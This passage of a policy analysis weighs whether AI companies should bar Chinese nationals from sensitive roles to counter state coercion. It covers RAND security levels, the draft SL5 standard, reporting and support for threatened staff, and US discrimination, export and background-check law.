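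But a state that switches targets can also switch methods. Tai Shen Kuo, the spy whose secrets Yu Xin Kang carried, got them from two Defense Department officials. According to Herbig, Kuo paid James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, for supposed opinion papers that drew on classified reports. He also paid for Gregg Bergersen's gambling trips to Las Vegas and held out the prospect of a lucrative job. Bergersen thought the information was going to Taiwan, but it was going to China. Kuo didn't need a hold over either man's family. If S turned from threats to bribery and deception, the lab would see fewer cases of coercion but could still lose its secrets.

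Exclusion could also weaken the controls. Suppose they stop 95 per cent of attempts at first, partly because employees report threats, but some employees stop reporting after the lab removes 200 of their colleagues. If the controls then stop less than 82.5 per cent of attempts, more than 0.14 will succeed each year, and the lab will be worse off than before it excluded anyone. This is one way Miles Brundage's claim that discrimination is counterproductive could be literally true. Nobody has measured whether exclusion would weaken the controls that much.

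A company knows only one of the formula's inputs, the number of employees in each group. It doesn't know either rate of attempted coercion or how the state would respond to exclusion. The share of attempts that controls stop depends on the company and on how hard the state tries. The example's rates may well be too high. At those rates, five such labs would face 14 attempts a year, or 70 over five years, yet no such case has become public. Either attempts are much rarer than that, or nearly all of them stay secret.

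## Whether access controls, reporting and support hold against a state

The effectiveness of a company's controls depends on the attacker. Two-person approval may be enough to stop an engineer who wants to sell a file, but it may be much less effective against a state that can work for years on one company. RAND built its AI security scale on this idea, so each level corresponds to an attacker that a company at that level should be able to stop.

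### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) developed the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. A follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same five classes of attacker to research ideas.

| Level | Attacker to stop | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
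|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | days | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | weeks | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders acting alone | 10 | months | up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading states | 100 | a year | up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion |

A company at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attacker in question, but at level 5, the top level, it need only be plausible to claim that the company would stop most such operations. The levels are estimates. For the 2026 report, 20 experts contributed judgements on which attacks were feasible and which defences would work, and nobody has published a test of those judgements against a real state operation.

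A coerced employee doesn't fit the scale well. Level 3 covers insiders, but typically a disgruntled employee with good access and few resources. A coerced engineer has the same access, plus an intelligence service that can provide advice and equipment and wait for the right moment. A company at level 3 therefore shouldn't assume it is safe from state coercion. Level 4 is the first level meant to stop foreign intelligence agencies, and the most capable states can run more than 100 operations at that level a year.

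### The draft standard for level 5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and former officials, published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of detailed requirements for level 5. It covers only measures that take years to prepare. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but this does not mean that they endorse it.

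Under the draft, a company would keep its weights in sealed-off "Weight Enclaves", inside a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code could run there. Two people would have to authorise any critical operation on the weights, and staff would enter the secure areas in pairs.

Every job would belong to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Thiergart and colleagues describe the lowest and highest levels and leave the exact boundaries between the middle levels to a companion document.

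| Tier | Access | Vetting | Monitoring | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | ordinary company systems | disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | non-disclosure agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | intermediate | deeper than SenL-1 | as for SenL-1 | none |
| SenL-3 | intermediate | deeper again | more intensive | reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
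| SenL-4 | intermediate, with an escort in secure areas | adds interviews with the employee and referees | more intensive again | giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | custody of weights, no escort needed | interviews, with screening repeated every 13 months | intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems | special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

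All staff, even those at SenL-1, would fill in a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. The government's form asks about relatives and close contacts abroad. If the private form does too, the company would learn about an engineer's parents in Chengdu whether the engineer was a naturalised citizen or a Chinese citizen. The scheme would then combine vetting all staff for foreign ties with controls that ignore origin.

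None of the draft's personnel controls excludes anyone because of citizenship. The draft reprints a passage from a US government security catalogue that lists citizenship and nationality among possible criteria for screening outside developers, but Thiergart and colleagues add no such requirement of their own. They also leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. The absence of a nationality rule is therefore weak evidence that level 5 does not need one.

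They are also unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, government information or new legal powers. Under an apparently later version of the screening rule, the SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, a company could either use the five tiers without the government or form a partnership in which government investigators and adjudicators vet its staff. The partnership would give the strongest assurance.

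That path could make citizenship a criterion again. The US government normally gives clearances only to citizens, so a company that relied on the existing clearance system would probably end up excluding its foreign staff from the top tier, even without adopting a nationality rule itself. A new legal arrangement could avoid this, but Congress or the executive branch would have to create it.

RAND's benchmark for protecting research ideas is more explicit. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have staff with access to the most sensitive ideas disclose any relationship that creates a risk of coercion, which is a form of vetting based on ties. At level 5, they would limit access to people within a single country's clearance system, such as cleared Americans, and would not routinely share the ideas with foreign-national staff. They allow for an equivalent way of verifying people.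 They describe what protection would probably require, without recommending that every company adopt these measures.

This is the best support in the technical literature for the view that neutral measures eventually stop being enough. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how much protection the limit adds. The specific benefit they mention is a more direct, though imperfect, defence against agents whom a state has planted in the company. A clearance investigation might uncover such an agent's false history, but an honest engineer who is threatened after joining has no false history to uncover.

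### Where AI companies stand

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. According to its own page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short and, on the present course, AI will probably automate much of AI research before level 5 is ready. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for automated research. Companies may therefore have their most valuable models for some time before they have the controls meant to protect them.

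Anthropic adopted stronger protections for its model weights in May 2025, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its safety policy at the time explicitly excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the threats those protections had to stop. That exclusion covers a coerced engineer with access to the weights.

The policy was since revised, and the 2026 version requires protection against insiders, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders "up to and including the CEO". Its recommendations for the industry name RAND's level 4, but that does not show that Anthropic has reached that level.

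In the May 2026 update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against "most attackers" who try to steal its weights, but can't guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers. It aims to finish most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027 it wants to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. This monitoring would apply to everyone and could detect an engineer suddenly reading files from another project. The records would also put a great deal of sensitive research in one place, which the company would have to protect.

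Anthropic also doubts that isolated networks are feasible in the next one or two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. The draft level 5 standard depends on an isolated network. If Anthropic is right, companies can't follow the draft in time and will need another way to stop a state.

Published evidence about other companies is older. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Both companies may have improved since. Nevo, who led RAND's original study, thought the country was still years from being able to protect AI against hostile states.

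In the talk *Security*, Thiergart said that AI companies sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Even RAND's benchmark for level 2 requires weights to stay on servers. The talk is undated, and Thiergart expected the practice to decline, so the talk is not good evidence about late 2026. But a company that still worked this way would be far from able to resist a state, whatever its policy on nationality.

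Controls can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a gap that it had missed for eleven months in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful use. That classifier guards against misuse and does not protect the model weights, but the gap is still a reason to doubt any estimate of a control's strength that assumes the control is always working.

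### Weights, code and ideas

Access controls work best for model weights because weights are huge and few people need to read them directly. RAND puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes and expects them to grow. Most employees only need to send a model questions and get answers, so a company can give them an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

The draft standard adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, but the rate isn't settled yet. At 100 kilobytes a second, a figure invented for illustration, 2 terabytes of weights would take about 231 days to leave. A 2,000-word description of a new training method, about 12 kilobytes, would take roughly a tenth of a second. The limit therefore strongly protects weights, even if every person involved is under threat, but doesn't protect the method.

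Source code is somewhere in between. Engineers need to read and change it all day, so a company can't keep it behind an interface in the same way, but the company can still separate projects, keep code off personal devices and flag unusual copying. Size helps a little too, since nobody can memorise tens of thousands of lines.

A model's architecture, the overall design of the network, is much smaller than its weights. RAND points out that an engineer could memorize it, and that many more people need to know it than need to read the weights. The same is true of many research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend. Their workshop participants said that the attention mechanism behind today's language models, one of the most important ideas in the field, is compact enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party.

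Such ideas are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that obtained a year's worth of ideas could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power, provided it had the engineers and chips to use them. Some ideas stay valuable for years, while others lose most of their value within a few weeks because competitors find them independently.

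The main nationality-neutral way to protect ideas is to divide them into compartments, so that each person knows only what their work requires. If a new training method has five parts and each team knows one, a coerced engineer can give away only that part. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have companies list who belongs to each compartment and enforce the boundaries technically. At level 5, they would bar people in the most sensitive compartments from working in any other.

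Dividing work this way is hard in research, where progress often comes from combining ideas across teams. The people who know how all five parts fit together would also remain attractive targets. Internal AI tools make the division harder to maintain, because a coding assistant with access to every project may accidentally reveal one team's work to another.

Companies can partly protect what people say in the office. The draft standard calls for soundproofed secure areas without windows, and RAND's level 4 measures include keeping personal phones out of sensitive rooms. OpenAI staff took about two days to find the recorder that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly planted. This suggests encouraging alertness, but the device could have recorded a lot of what executives said in meetings by then.

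A company can't control what employees say to their families at home. Under RAND's level 5 measures for protecting ideas, staff could discuss the ideas only in approved places, could not work on them from home, would need permission for some travel and might have to live on site. These rules are neutral because they could apply equally to everyone, but few researchers would accept such a job. Even then, the rules couldn't physically stop someone from talking if their parents were under threat. Experts in RAND's study mostly agreed that strong protection was both necessary against states and very costly, but disagreed about when it was worth the cost.

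Nationality-neutral controls on model weights could plausibly become strong enough that a nationality rule would add little. To protect ideas, a company depends much more on employees choosing to report coercion.

### How often people report pressure

Nobody has counted how many people states have pressured in any technical workplace, so the share who report it is unknown. The closest evidence concerns students. For a 2021 report on Australian universities, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 pro-democracy students from mainland China and Hong Kong. It verified three cases in which police in China had visited or asked to meet a student's family over the student's activities in Australia. Most of the students who had been harassed did not tell their university, and many thought it cared more about its relationship with China.

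Amnesty International interviewed 32 Chinese and Hong Kong students in Europe and North America for a 2024 report. Almost a third of those from mainland China said that officials had harassed their families to stop them from criticising the government. This is a small sample of people with unusual political exposure, so the proportion doesn't carry over to engineers. A student can also satisfy the police by keeping quiet, while an engineer would have to commit a serious crime and may therefore be more willing to ask for help.

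People with US security clearances must report any attempt to blackmail or coerce them into giving up classified information. American defence contractors send the government thousands of reports of suspicious contacts each year. This shows that people use a reporting channel when they know about it and must use it. But many of those reports concern things like unsolicited emails, which employees can mention without risk, so they are weak evidence of whether someone would report a call from a frightened sister.

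Reporting also matters more for protecting ideas than for protecting weights. Suppose that technical controls stop 80 per cent of attempts to get weights through a coerced employee but only 10 per cent of attempts to get ideas. If half of the employees in the remaining cases report the threat in time and the rest give in, 10 per cent of attempts on weights succeed, compared with 45 per cent of attempts on ideas. If only a quarter report it, the figures rise to 15 and 67.5 per cent. A company can therefore tolerate some unreported threats if it is worried mainly about its weights, but not if it is worried about its ideas.

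### Whether nationality rules discourage reporting

Opponents of nationality rules say the rules discourage reporting because disclosure then threatens a career. Aviation provides a fairly direct test of this. American pilots can lose their permission to fly if they disclose certain medical conditions. In a survey of 3,765 pilots published in 2022, William Hoffman and colleagues found that 56 per cent had avoided seeking health care because they feared this, and about 27 per cent had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. The pilots chose to take part, which may have inflated the figures, but it is hard to dismiss the result when about a quarter of such a large group admitted to concealment.

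However, the pilots' problem arises more with ties-based vetting than with a nationality rule. If a nationality rule already bars a Chinese citizen from a job, they can't lose that job by reporting a phone call from the police. An engineer who got the job after a review of her family ties can lose it by reporting such a call, because the call is new evidence that the state might use those ties.

A nationality rule might also discourage reporting, though less directly. A Chinese citizen in a less sensitive role might fear that one report would persuade managers to extend the rule to their role. A naturalised colleague might expect the company to treat any approach by a foreign state as a sign of disloyalty. Both fears would affect people who remain at the company after it has excluded others. This effect is a reasonable suspicion, but nobody has tested it by comparing reporting before and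 after a company adopted such a rule.

Supporters of vetting reply that vetted staff have more reason to disclose. They have agreed to report foreign contacts, may face punishment for hiding one, and know whom to call. The company also knows about their families from the vetting, so an employee who reports something about a brother in Chengdu reveals less by doing so. That prior knowledge is a real advantage over a system in which the company asks nothing until something goes wrong.

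But pilots also have a legal duty to disclose and can face prosecution for lying. A legal duty alone does not overcome the fear of losing a career. How a company treats the first few people who report probably matters more than the wording of its policy. It could promise that anyone who promptly reports a threat will keep their pay and seniority, even if it has to limit their access for a while. It could make this promise under any of the three approaches, though employees would find it hardest to believe if the company had already dismissed colleagues for their nationality.

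Routinely rotating everyone in high-privilege roles would make it safer to move an engineer who has reported a threat, because the move would not make the reason obvious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend rotating people in these roles so that replacements can spot misuse.

### Help for employees and their relatives

Nevo proposes clear procedures for AI company staff to contact government agencies when threatened, and possibly, in future, special protection for key people who could undermine security alone. A company could add legal help and secure housing. These measures mostly protect the employee, who is the easier person to protect. The personnel rules in the draft level 5 standard cover screening, monitoring and agreements, but not help for someone under threat.

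American organisations outside technology have faced this problem before. In 2014 Chinese authorities detained three brothers of Shohret Hoshur, a naturalised American who reported on Xinjiang for Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Hoshur kept reporting throughout, so pressure through relatives does not always work, even when the state carries out its threat. But although American officials raised the case, China held two of the brothers for more than a year, until the end of 2015, and kept the third in prison.

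Getting a relative out can take much longer. Nury Turkel, a Uyghur American lawyer, once chaired the US government's commission on international religious freedom. He had not seen his mother for about two decades when China let her leave in November 2024, around the time of a prisoner exchange. Few engineers are as well known, and an engineer who reports secretly can't campaign in the press.

The US government can admit some people at risk under a 1949 law, which allows up to 100 admissions a year, including immediate family, when they serve national security or intelligence work. But a visa doesn't help someone whose own government won't let them travel, and China's recent travel curbs extend to some families of AI specialists. Offering to bring relatives over would work best before any threat, while they can still leave. A company could pay for immigration lawyers for all employees with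 parents abroad, without asking whether anyone has threatened them.

Support therefore does little to remove a determined state's leverage. It mainly helps by giving a frightened employee a reason to call the company, which can then limit what that person could hand over. An engineer who can no longer reach the weights can truthfully tell the officer so, although the officer may not believe it or may punish the family anyway.

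### What companies and the government did in 2026

AI companies hired many more people to counter spying. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. By mid-November, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from 9 the year before, and the chipmaker Nvidia had hired 16. Most of the jobs paid between $200,000 and $500,000. A former Secret Service agent told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply.

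These numbers show that the companies take the threat seriously, but they don't measure how well the companies are protected. New investigators need time to learn what behaviour is normal in a research company. They could make reporting much easier if employees trust them, or harder if employees see them mainly as people who investigate foreigners.

Access controls, reporting and support protect a company only if they also apply to its most senior people, whom security staff must be able to challenge. In November 2026 Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials reportedly believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. He stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive, but the board reinstated him later that month. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board did not think company secrets had leaked. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune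 that by the time security staff raise concerns, an executive may be too emotionally involved to listen.

The federal government reportedly moved the other way in one respect by disbanding the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments set up in 2023 to keep hostile states from illegally acquiring advanced American technology. The strike force helped coordinate the case against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. The FBI can still investigate such cases, and the effect on AI companies is hard to judge from outside. But a company's own investigators can't arrest a foreign officer or negotiate on behalf of an employee's relative, so the more a company relies on employees to report threats, the more it needs a government that can act on those reports.

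## What employment and export law allow an AI company to do

American discrimination law limits a company's freedom to keep Chinese citizens out of sensitive jobs, even if it decides that neutral controls are not enough. Export law, however, sometimes requires the company to treat them differently. Several companies have paid penalties after assuming that export rules excused them from discrimination law.

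### Discrimination by citizenship

The main federal rule on citizenship discrimination in employment, the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020), applies to employers with more than three employees and covers hiring, firing and recruitment for a fee. It forbids discrimination by citizenship status only against "protected individuals", who are US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum, and recent permanent residents. Permanent residents usually become eligible for citizenship after five years, and they lose this protection if they don't apply within six months of becoming eligible.

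People on work visas never have this protection. A company that turns down Zhou, the Chinese engineer on a work visa from the earlier example, because he is not American does not break this law, though it may break others. It would break this law by rejecting, for the same reason, a Chinese citizen who got a green card last year.

A ban on one nationality is harder to classify. The Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision* describes citizenship status as including a person's current or prior immigration status. A company that barred a Chinese engineer but not a Canadian one, when both held green cards, might argue that it did not discriminate by citizenship status because their immigration status was the same. That defence is risky because the Chinese engineer could have had the job by becoming an American citizen, and it comes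 close to admitting discrimination by national origin.

The law lets companies prefer a US citizen to a non-citizen if the two are equally qualified, but that seldom helps when a company wants a particular researcher for rare skills. The ban doesn't mention assigning work to existing staff, so it probably doesn't cover moving a permanent resident off a project.

The most important exception applies where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires an employer to discriminate by citizenship. A company with a classified contract can therefore reserve the classified jobs for citizens. A company's own belief that a restriction would improve security is not enough for the exception to apply.

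### National origin and alienage

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating by national origin, but not by citizenship. It protects visa holders as well as citizens. It applies to job assignments as well as hiring and firing, as Mondaq's *EEOC Puts Employers on Notice* points out, so it would cover a rule that kept existing staff away from model weights.

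The Supreme Court distinguished citizenship from national origin in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973). Farah, a clothing maker in Texas, had refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen and permanent resident, because it employed only American citizens. The Court ruled 8–1 for the company. It held that national origin meant the country a person or their ancestors came from, and it found no such discrimination at Farah, where people of Mexican ancestry made up more than 96 per cent of the staff at the San Antonio division. But it added that a citizenship rule is unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.

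Farah turned away all foreign citizens. The case would help a company much less if it turned away only Chinese citizens, since nearly all Chinese citizens were born in China or have Chinese ancestry. The company could reply that it hires Chinese Americans, as Farah hired Mexican Americans, and that it is worried about what the Chinese state can do to its own citizens. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that reply is sufficient.

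Title VII has a national-security exception that lets an employer reject or dismiss someone who fails a security requirement for a position. The requirement must belong to a security programme under a federal statute or executive order, so a company's internal programme does not qualify.

Section 1324b and Title VII make it easier to exclude every visa holder than to exclude only Chinese visa holders. A rule that admitted only citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum would comply with section 1324b and probably with Title VII. But it would target the risk of coercion poorly, because it ignores where a person's family lives.

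The main remaining obstacle to such a rule is section 1981, a civil rights law from just after the Civil War. It gives all persons the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts, "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Courts agree that it covers race but disagree about whether it also stops private employers from discriminating against noncitizens, which lawyers call alienage discrimination. The federal appeals court covering Texas held in 1987 that it does not, and the one covering New York held in 1998 that it does.

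In 2024 the federal appeals court covering California, where most leading AI companies are based, let a naturalised American sue Meta under section 1981 for allegedly preferring visa holders. The court's reasoning makes a suit by a foreigner rejected for a job plausible too. Such a suit could be expensive, because section 1981 has no cap on damages and usually allows four years to sue. It is less clear that section 1981 would stop a company from singling out one foreign nationality, because the Supreme Court has read the statute to cover ancestry but not country of origin alone.

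### When an employee's work counts as an export

Under export law, a company first checks whether the technology is controlled. The rule published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security covers the release of "technology" and source code to a foreign person in the United States. It does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. If the technology is controlled, the company treats its release to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, then checks whether an export there would need a licence.

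The deemed export rule does not cover permanent residents, whatever their citizenship, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The government treats them as part of the American workforce, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can work on controlled technology without a licence on the same terms as someone born in the United States.

For everyone else, it can matter a great deal whether the commercial or the arms rules apply, because the arms rules (22 C.F.R. § 120.50) also count past citizenships. An engineer born in Chengdu who later became Canadian is therefore Canadian under the commercial rules, but both Canadian and Chinese under the arms rules.

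The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for its staff, says the State Department looks at country of birth, but the regulation's definition mentions only citizenship and residency. The two usually give the same answer, because most people born in China were Chinese citizens at birth, but they could differ for a child born in Beijing to Canadian diplomats.

Where the commercial rules require a licence, the employer applies separately for each person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk of diversion. Khawam and Schnabel explain in Just Security that the employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Officials can make approval conditional on a technology control plan. Nationals of partner countries can often use an exception to the licence requirement, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

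The policy of refusing arms-export licences for Chinese nationals is a particular problem for AI companies, because a tester cannot always know beforehand whether a model's answer will fall under commercial or arms export rules. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests but let them use models for other purposes.

### How much of an AI company's work export law covers

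These licence requirements probably do not cover most of an AI company's secrets at present. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce's control list has no entry for model weights, because the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have created one in May 2025. Direct access to the weights would probably count as a release of technology, but a release needs a licence only if the technology is controlled.

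The essay argues that chatting with a model is probably not a release of the model. The user sees answers but not the weights, architecture or source code, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The possibility that someone could train a rival model on the answers probably doesn't change this, because the rule excludes object code even though a determined engineer can work back from it to source code. Another theory is that an individual answer can be controlled technology, for instance if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. Khawam and Schnabel's advice on weapons-related tests depends on this theory.

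The Commerce Department can immediately require a company to get a licence by sending it a private notice called an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, usually naming specific counterparties. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic instead covered foreign nationals everywhere.

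Without such a letter, a company that wanted to keep Chinese citizens away from an unpublished training method could seldom claim that export law required this. It would have to defend the restriction under discrimination law.

### Companies that went too far

The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) revises its April 2023 guidance on how employment and export law interact. Its main point is that the export rules contain no hiring requirements. A company may need permission to share a controlled file with an employee, but that does not entitle it to advertise the job for citizens only.

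The guidance lets companies ask about citizenship or immigration status where a job involves controlled items. They should explain why they are asking and keep this check separate from Form I-9, which employers use to confirm that a new employee may work in the United States. Employees choose which of the accepted documents to show for Form I-9, and many of those documents do not reveal citizenship.

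On the same day as the guidance, the Justice Department announced a settlement with General Motors, which had combined the two checks. Its investigators found that until at least September 2021 the company had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before starting work, although export law treats permanent residents like citizens. General Motors paid $365,000, agreed to separate the checks and accepted monitoring.

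Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 to settle a discrimination claim over its policy of hiring only citizens and permanent residents, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Settles with Honda Aircraft on Discrimination Claim Related to Export Controls*. The Justice Department also settled with American CyberSystems, a staffing company whose advertisement for a job involving controlled material left out refugees and people with asylum.

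In the largest case, the Justice Department alleged in August 2023 that SpaceX had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for more than three years and had refused to hire them. Its recruiters had said that export law allowed them to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The jobs included cooks and dishwashers as well as engineers. SpaceX denied wrongdoing and said in a court filing that export laws put "strict limitations on who it can employ", according to Fox Business' *DOJ seeks to drop immigration case against Musk's SpaceX*.

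No judge ruled on the merits of the case. A federal court in Texas halted the proceedings at SpaceX's request, finding that the system of administrative judges hearing the case was probably unconstitutional. The department dropped the case after the change of administration, and a judge dismissed it "with prejudice" on 24 February 2025, so the department cannot bring the same claims again. SpaceX's own suit then ended as moot, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ Drops Case Against SpaceX for Discriminatory Hiring Practices Against Immigrants*.

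None of these companies had singled out one nationality. SpaceX accepted permanent residents from any country, and the department objected to the documents General Motors demanded. If the department could object to practices like these, a company that openly refused to hire Chinese green-card holders would have little hope of defending itself by citing export law.

### Enforcement since 2025

The Justice Department dropped the SpaceX case while shifting its attention to US workers. In 2025 it relaunched an initiative against companies that prefer visa holders to Americans, and it announced a first settlement of $71,916. In October 2026 the delivery company Instacart agreed to pay $5 million over alleged discrimination against US workers (Budd, 2026, *Delivery Company Pays $5M to Settle Immigration Case*).

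The initiative's thirteenth settlement was with OpenAI. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, from August 2026, concerns jobs for which OpenAI was sponsoring foreign employees for green cards. A sponsor must first look for qualified Americans. Investigators found that OpenAI had left these jobs off its careers website, asked for paper applications by post, and advertised on the radio late at night. It agreed to pay $3.2 million over fewer than ten positions, or more than $320,000 for each. The statute's civil penalty for a first violation was at most $2,000 per person before adjustments for inflation, so back pay at AI salaries can far exceed the penalty.

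That settlement also matters for export law, because the deemed-export rule does not apply to employees with green cards. A company that sponsors its Chinese staff for green cards to avoid needing licences must first give American applicants a fair chance at the jobs. The staff may then wait years, since US law limits green cards by country of birth and demand from people born in China exceeds the limit.

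The Justice Department still holds to its reading of export law. Its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* records that a staffing company agreed in January 2026 to train its staff with the export-control guidance, and that a manufacturer agreed in March to correct an incomplete description of who counts as a US person. In an earlier case, a naturalised American said that a staffing company had withdrawn a job offer after she showed it her naturalisation certificate, and she received $5,600.

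An AI company that excluded Chinese visa holders today would probably attract little interest from this office, which has no power to protect them from citizenship discrimination. A company that excluded naturalised Americans born in China would run a much bigger risk. Federal priorities can also change before the time limit on a private lawsuit expires. Under section 1981, an engineer turned away in December 2026 could still sue in 2030.

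### California's background-check law

If a company uses an outside agency to vet people for foreign ties, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when the agency reports on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The company must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission, and offer them a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence. In testimony quoted by Khawam and Schnabel, he said that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Suppose a report found that police in Chengdu had begun visiting an engineer's brother. If the engineer was already under pressure, the officer handling her could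 demand her copy of the report and learn what the company knew and perhaps who had told the company.

The right to a copy of the report also protects applicants from faulty investigations. Many Chinese people share a name once it is written in Roman letters, so an agency may confuse an applicant with someone else. The applicant can correct the mistake only if they see the report.

The law restricts an employer's ability to vet people secretly more than its ability to vet them at all. A company can ask everyone in a role to fill in a questionnaire about close relatives abroad, as in the SL5 Task Force's draft standard. It can also use its own investigators, although it must generally give people copies of the public records it collects about them. Employers need not give notice when they suspect the person of wrongdoing, but this exception does not cover routine screening or an engineer who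 has been threatened and has done nothing wrong. A company that breaks the law can owe each person at least $10,000, except in class actions.

Khawam and Schnabel propose that Congress override these procedures only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. That would remove the obstacle Lyons describes, but the people in those jobs would need some other way to challenge a false report.

### The four measures under American law

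The table applies these rules to a company in California with a few dozen jobs that give access to raw model weights.

| Measure | Discrimination law | Export law | California's background-check law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself bars Chinese citizens | high risk | a defence only for work that needs a licence | little effect |
| A federal order requires the same ban | probably lawful if the order is valid and clear | the order may be an export rule | little effect |
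| Ties-based vetting for everyone in these jobs | lawful in principle, risky if it excludes mostly people from one country | doesn't replace licences | makes confidential outside reports difficult |
| Neutral rule: two people approve every copy | low risk | the company must still check who needs a licence | little effect |

A company that adopts its own ban could face claims of national-origin discrimination from anyone it excludes, and of citizenship discrimination from recent green-card holders it refuses to hire. Its legal position would be stronger if it restricted only work for which the government had refused a licence, since it would then be obeying the law.

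The effect of a federal order depends largely on its wording. A letter that requires a licence restricts what the company may share but, on the Justice Department's reading of export law, not whom it may employ. A company that relied on such a letter to dismiss people could still be sued. An executive order that set up a security programme and named the jobs it covered would fit the exceptions in both section 1324b and Title VII.

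Who issues the order also matters. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), five Chinese permanent residents living in San Francisco challenged a rule that kept non-citizens out of most federal jobs. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because the Civil Service Commission had justified it with concerns outside its responsibilities, such as foreign policy. President Ford reimposed the ban by executive order within months, and lower courts upheld it. The case concerned government jobs, but it suggests that a ban from the president or Congress would be more likely to survive a challenge than one from a single agency.

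Ties-based vetting can have a disparate impact, which means that a rule that looks neutral excludes far more people from one group. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, a company that refused everyone with close family in China would pass 20 per cent of those born there and 98 per cent of the rest. Federal guidelines treat a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign, and here the rate for employees born in China is about a fifth of the rate for the others. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but employees can still bring them.

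The company could argue that the vetting is job-related and necessary for the business. The employees could then try to show that a less discriminatory measure would have worked as well, such as two-person approval by people with different ties. A court would have to decide whether neutral controls are enough against a state, using evidence about one company's controls. The company would be much more likely to win if it used the vetting answers to choose pairs of approvers than if it used them to refuse people.

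Government agencies have won this kind of case. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a federal appeals court ruled for the FBI, which had declined to hire an applicant of Cuban origin with relatives in Cuba. But the FBI could rely on classified evidence that only the judges saw, whereas a private company would have to defend its decision publicly.

A nationality-neutral rule is the easiest to defend, but a company that handles controlled technology can't ignore nationality completely. It has to find out which employees need a licence and keep them from working with that technology until they have one.

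### Britain and the European Union

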